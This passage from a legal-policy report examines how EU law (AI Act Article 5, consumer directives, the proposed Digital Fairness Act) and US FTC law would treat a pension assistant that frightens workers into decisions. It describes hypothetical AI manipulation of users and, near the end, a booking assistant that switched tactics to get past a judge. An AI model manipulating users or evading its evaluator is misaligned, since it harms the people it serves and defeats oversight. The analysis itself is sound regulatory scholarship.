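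A different ban, Article 5(1)(f), could apply even if the assistant causes no harm. It prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face, so an assistant that only analyses what the worker types is probably outside this ban. But if the assistant infers anxiety from her voice, the operator could be in breach before it sends any frightening messages. An engineer could check for such inferences without needing a user model.

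### Consumer law and the average consumer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on unfair selling since 2005, does not require significant harm. It protects only consumers, whereas the AI Act protects anyone. If the worker counts as a consumer when she deals with the operator, the second version could be unfair even though the pension is good for her.

Under the directive, a misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful if it causes the average consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) quotes the usual description of this consumer as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". That description fits badly with research on defaults, in which most people seem to keep the preset option whether or not they are circumspect.

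The Court of Justice addressed this conflict in November 2024. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers a personal loan and an insurance policy together. Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2024), a blog by consumer-law scholars, recounts that the Italian authority asked for a seven-day gap between the two contracts. The bank did not comply, insisting that customers knew the loan did not depend on the insurance. The authority then found the practice aggressive because, in its view, presenting the products together exploited framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how options are presented. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer can have such biases.

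The Court held that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions but, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), added that not every risk of a bias materially distorts behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling "a cautious update" of the benchmark. In the pension case, evidence that the default works through inertia would now be relevant, but an authority would still have to show that the default materially distorts workers' decisions.

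*European “consumer” notion* (Luzak, 2025) points out that the Court's ruling also emphasized that a practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer. An assistant that manipulates the most trusting 2 percent of workers might therefore be allowed if a court considered its effect on the average worker. When a trader directs a practice at a group, the directive partly closes this gap by applying the test to the average member of that group. A court would then have to decide whether people selected one at a time by an algorithm form a group.

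Consumer organizations want a larger change. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC asks legislators to redefine the average consumer to reflect that everyone is potentially vulnerable online. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes to make exploiting digital vulnerability a breach of a trader's professional duties. Both proposals would make it easier to challenge an assistant that targets a worker's anxiety, because an authority would not have to assume that the worker is well informed and careful.

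Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, is closer to a direct ban on manipulative design. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their decisions. But it applies only to online platforms, and an employer's pension assistant is probably not one. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. Where Article 25 applies, the European Commission also treats the banned designs as manipulative techniques under the AI Act if they are likely to cause significant harm.

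The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the underlying model. Its signatories agree to assess and reduce four systemic risks from the most capable models, including harmful manipulation. The manipulation it targets is strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. The company that developed the model behind the pension assistant could therefore follow the code while the operator used the model to frighten its customers.

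American law has a still more general standard. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a statute that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices and doesn't mention AI. A practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Frightening a worker into a good pension would be hard to challenge as unfair, but it might still be deceptive if the assistant presented itself as a neutral adviser. The Commission is conducting an inquiry into AI companies, which may produce evidence about how they test for such conduct but doesn't establish that any of them broke the law.

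### The European position in December 2026

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to think a system breaks the rules. If a case crosses borders, the European Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited, so that countries don't reach different decisions about the same assistant.

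An amending law called the AI Omnibus added a ninth prohibited practice to the AI Act on 2 December 2026. The new ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists all nine practices, with manipulation and exploitation still at the top.

The new ban is much easier to turn into a specification than the manipulation ban. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes its conditions. A provider breaks it if generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A tester can enter prompts and check the output. Deciding whether safeguards are adequate still requires judgement, but nobody has to show that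 an image changed a viewer's decisions. Testers can't check for manipulation by looking at the output alone, because the same sentence can inform one worker and distort another's judgement.

The European Commission proposed a broader change to consumer law on 11 November 2026. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states, keeping the directive's general rules and adding new ones. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

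EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the act's main provisions. Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would extend the Digital Services Act's rule beyond platforms, so it could cover the pension assistant. The Commission could enforce some of the rules itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The act would keep the current directive's exception for financial services, which allows countries to set stricter rules for products such as pensions.

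The proposal would also widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer beyond disability, age and credulity to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. A worker whose father has just died poor would have a better claim under this wording than under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising omits a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment.

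Alongside the general ban, an annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it has 62 entries, ten of them manipulative interface designs. Those ten include:

- creating the impression that a product is scarce;
- presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice;
- making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one.

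Two days before publication, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentioned fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions.

Other articles cover software that makes contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds or none, and could change this setting at any time. If the rule covered the pension assistant, the assistant could not enrol a worker without her confirmation unless she had chosen to allow that. An engineer could check that the software meets this condition, and it would protect part of her autonomy without anyone having to define manipulation.

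### Whether the undefined terms make the ban unworkable

One criticism of Article 5 is that nobody can comply with a rule whose main terms are undefined. The AI Act does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, nor does it define vulnerabilities or significant harm. An operator that runs an equivalence test has to choose a margin, but the Act does not specify whether a one-percentage-point rise in sales of the expensive fund is acceptable. The size of the fines makes this uncertainty especially troubling.

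The European Commission's guidelines only partly answer this criticism. The Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines, but it also favours a comprehensive approach to assessing harm, and a precautionary one for vulnerable groups. Suppose the frightening message leads workers into a slightly worse fund that costs each of them €3,000 over a career. This would probably count as a minor loss under a narrow reading, but might not under a precautionary one if the workers were poor. The Commission stresses that its examples are only indicative and that each case needs its own assessment.

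Defenders of the ban can reply that law often relies on open standards. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a numerical definition of care, and their decisions gradually make the standard clearer. National courts have also applied the average consumer standard for years, using their own judgement about how a typical person would react, and *Compass Banca* clarified how biases fit into it.

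The record of consumer law gives some support to both sides. The European Commission reports that a review of three consumer directives, covering 2017 to 2023, found that their general principles had provided the certainty businesses needed, but also found gaps and legal uncertainty. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page, the directives only partly achieved their aims, in part because of insufficient enforcement.

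The reply shows that the ban is workable for clear cases. A court doesn't need an agreed theory of manipulation to condemn an assistant that uses workers' fears to sell them an overpriced fund. The reply is less convincing for a developer who needs an answer before release, since rulings usually come after people have used the product. The Court's answer on cognitive biases came 19 years after the directive. Personalized messages may also make precedents less useful, because a ruling on a message to one worker doesn't necessarily settle what an updated model may write to another.

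In assessing a case, the European Commission would consider whether the operator could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it. An operator can prepare evidence on both points, such as trial results, records of how it selected messages and a log of the problems it fixed. This evidence could also count against an operator that found a problem and released the assistant anyway.

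### Listed practices and general standards

A listed practice is much easier to check than a general standard, because the authority doesn't have to prove that the practice distorted anyone's decision. The table applies both kinds of rule to the pension assistant. The entries are inferences based on the assumption that the worker is a consumer.

| Conduct | On a list? | Under a general standard | What a check needs |
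|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a deadline for joining | Yes, in the 2005 directive, which bans false claims that an offer is open only briefly | Probably unfair | The transcript and the pension rules |
| Labelling the refusal button "I'd rather be poor at eighty" | Yes, in the proposed annex | Probably unfair | The screen |
| Showing the matching payment and omitting the annual charge | Probably not | Misleading, if the charge matters to the decision | The screen and a judgement about which facts matter |
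| Sending the poverty message only to anxious workers | Probably not | Depends on its effect and on the worker's circumstances | The data behind the choice, and a trial or user model |

Lists of prohibited practices also have difficult cases. Whether a button makes refusal look like the wrong choice depends partly on how people read it. Some might read "Continue without employer matching" as a fair warning, and others as a reproach. But they would be disagreeing about one button, which is a much narrower question than what manipulation is.

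A list's main weakness is that an operator can avoid its exact terms. Software that tries many wordings and keeps the most profitable will stop using the banned wordings and may settle on others that work just as well. This can happen without anyone planning it. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, switched tactics to get past a judge.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act has several defences against this. The Commission could add interface designs to the list by delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this power and want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, because offline selling changes too. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how far the Commission may extend outright bans this way, since EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature. The Commission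 also can't respond to a new practice until someone notices it, which may take a long time if every worker sees a different message.

Another article would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. This would help against obvious evasion, but it is a general standard, so an authority would have to decide whether a new wording undermines a rule or complies with it.

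General standards depend on what an influence does to people, however the operator words it, which makes them harder to evade but also harder to check. An authority may need a trial, a user model or a judgement about the average worker, and an operator can dispute each of them. A developer could program the assistant to avoid the listed designs, and in many cases prove that it does. That proof would not protect the operator if the assistant frightened workers in some other way, because the general ban in Article 10 would still apply.
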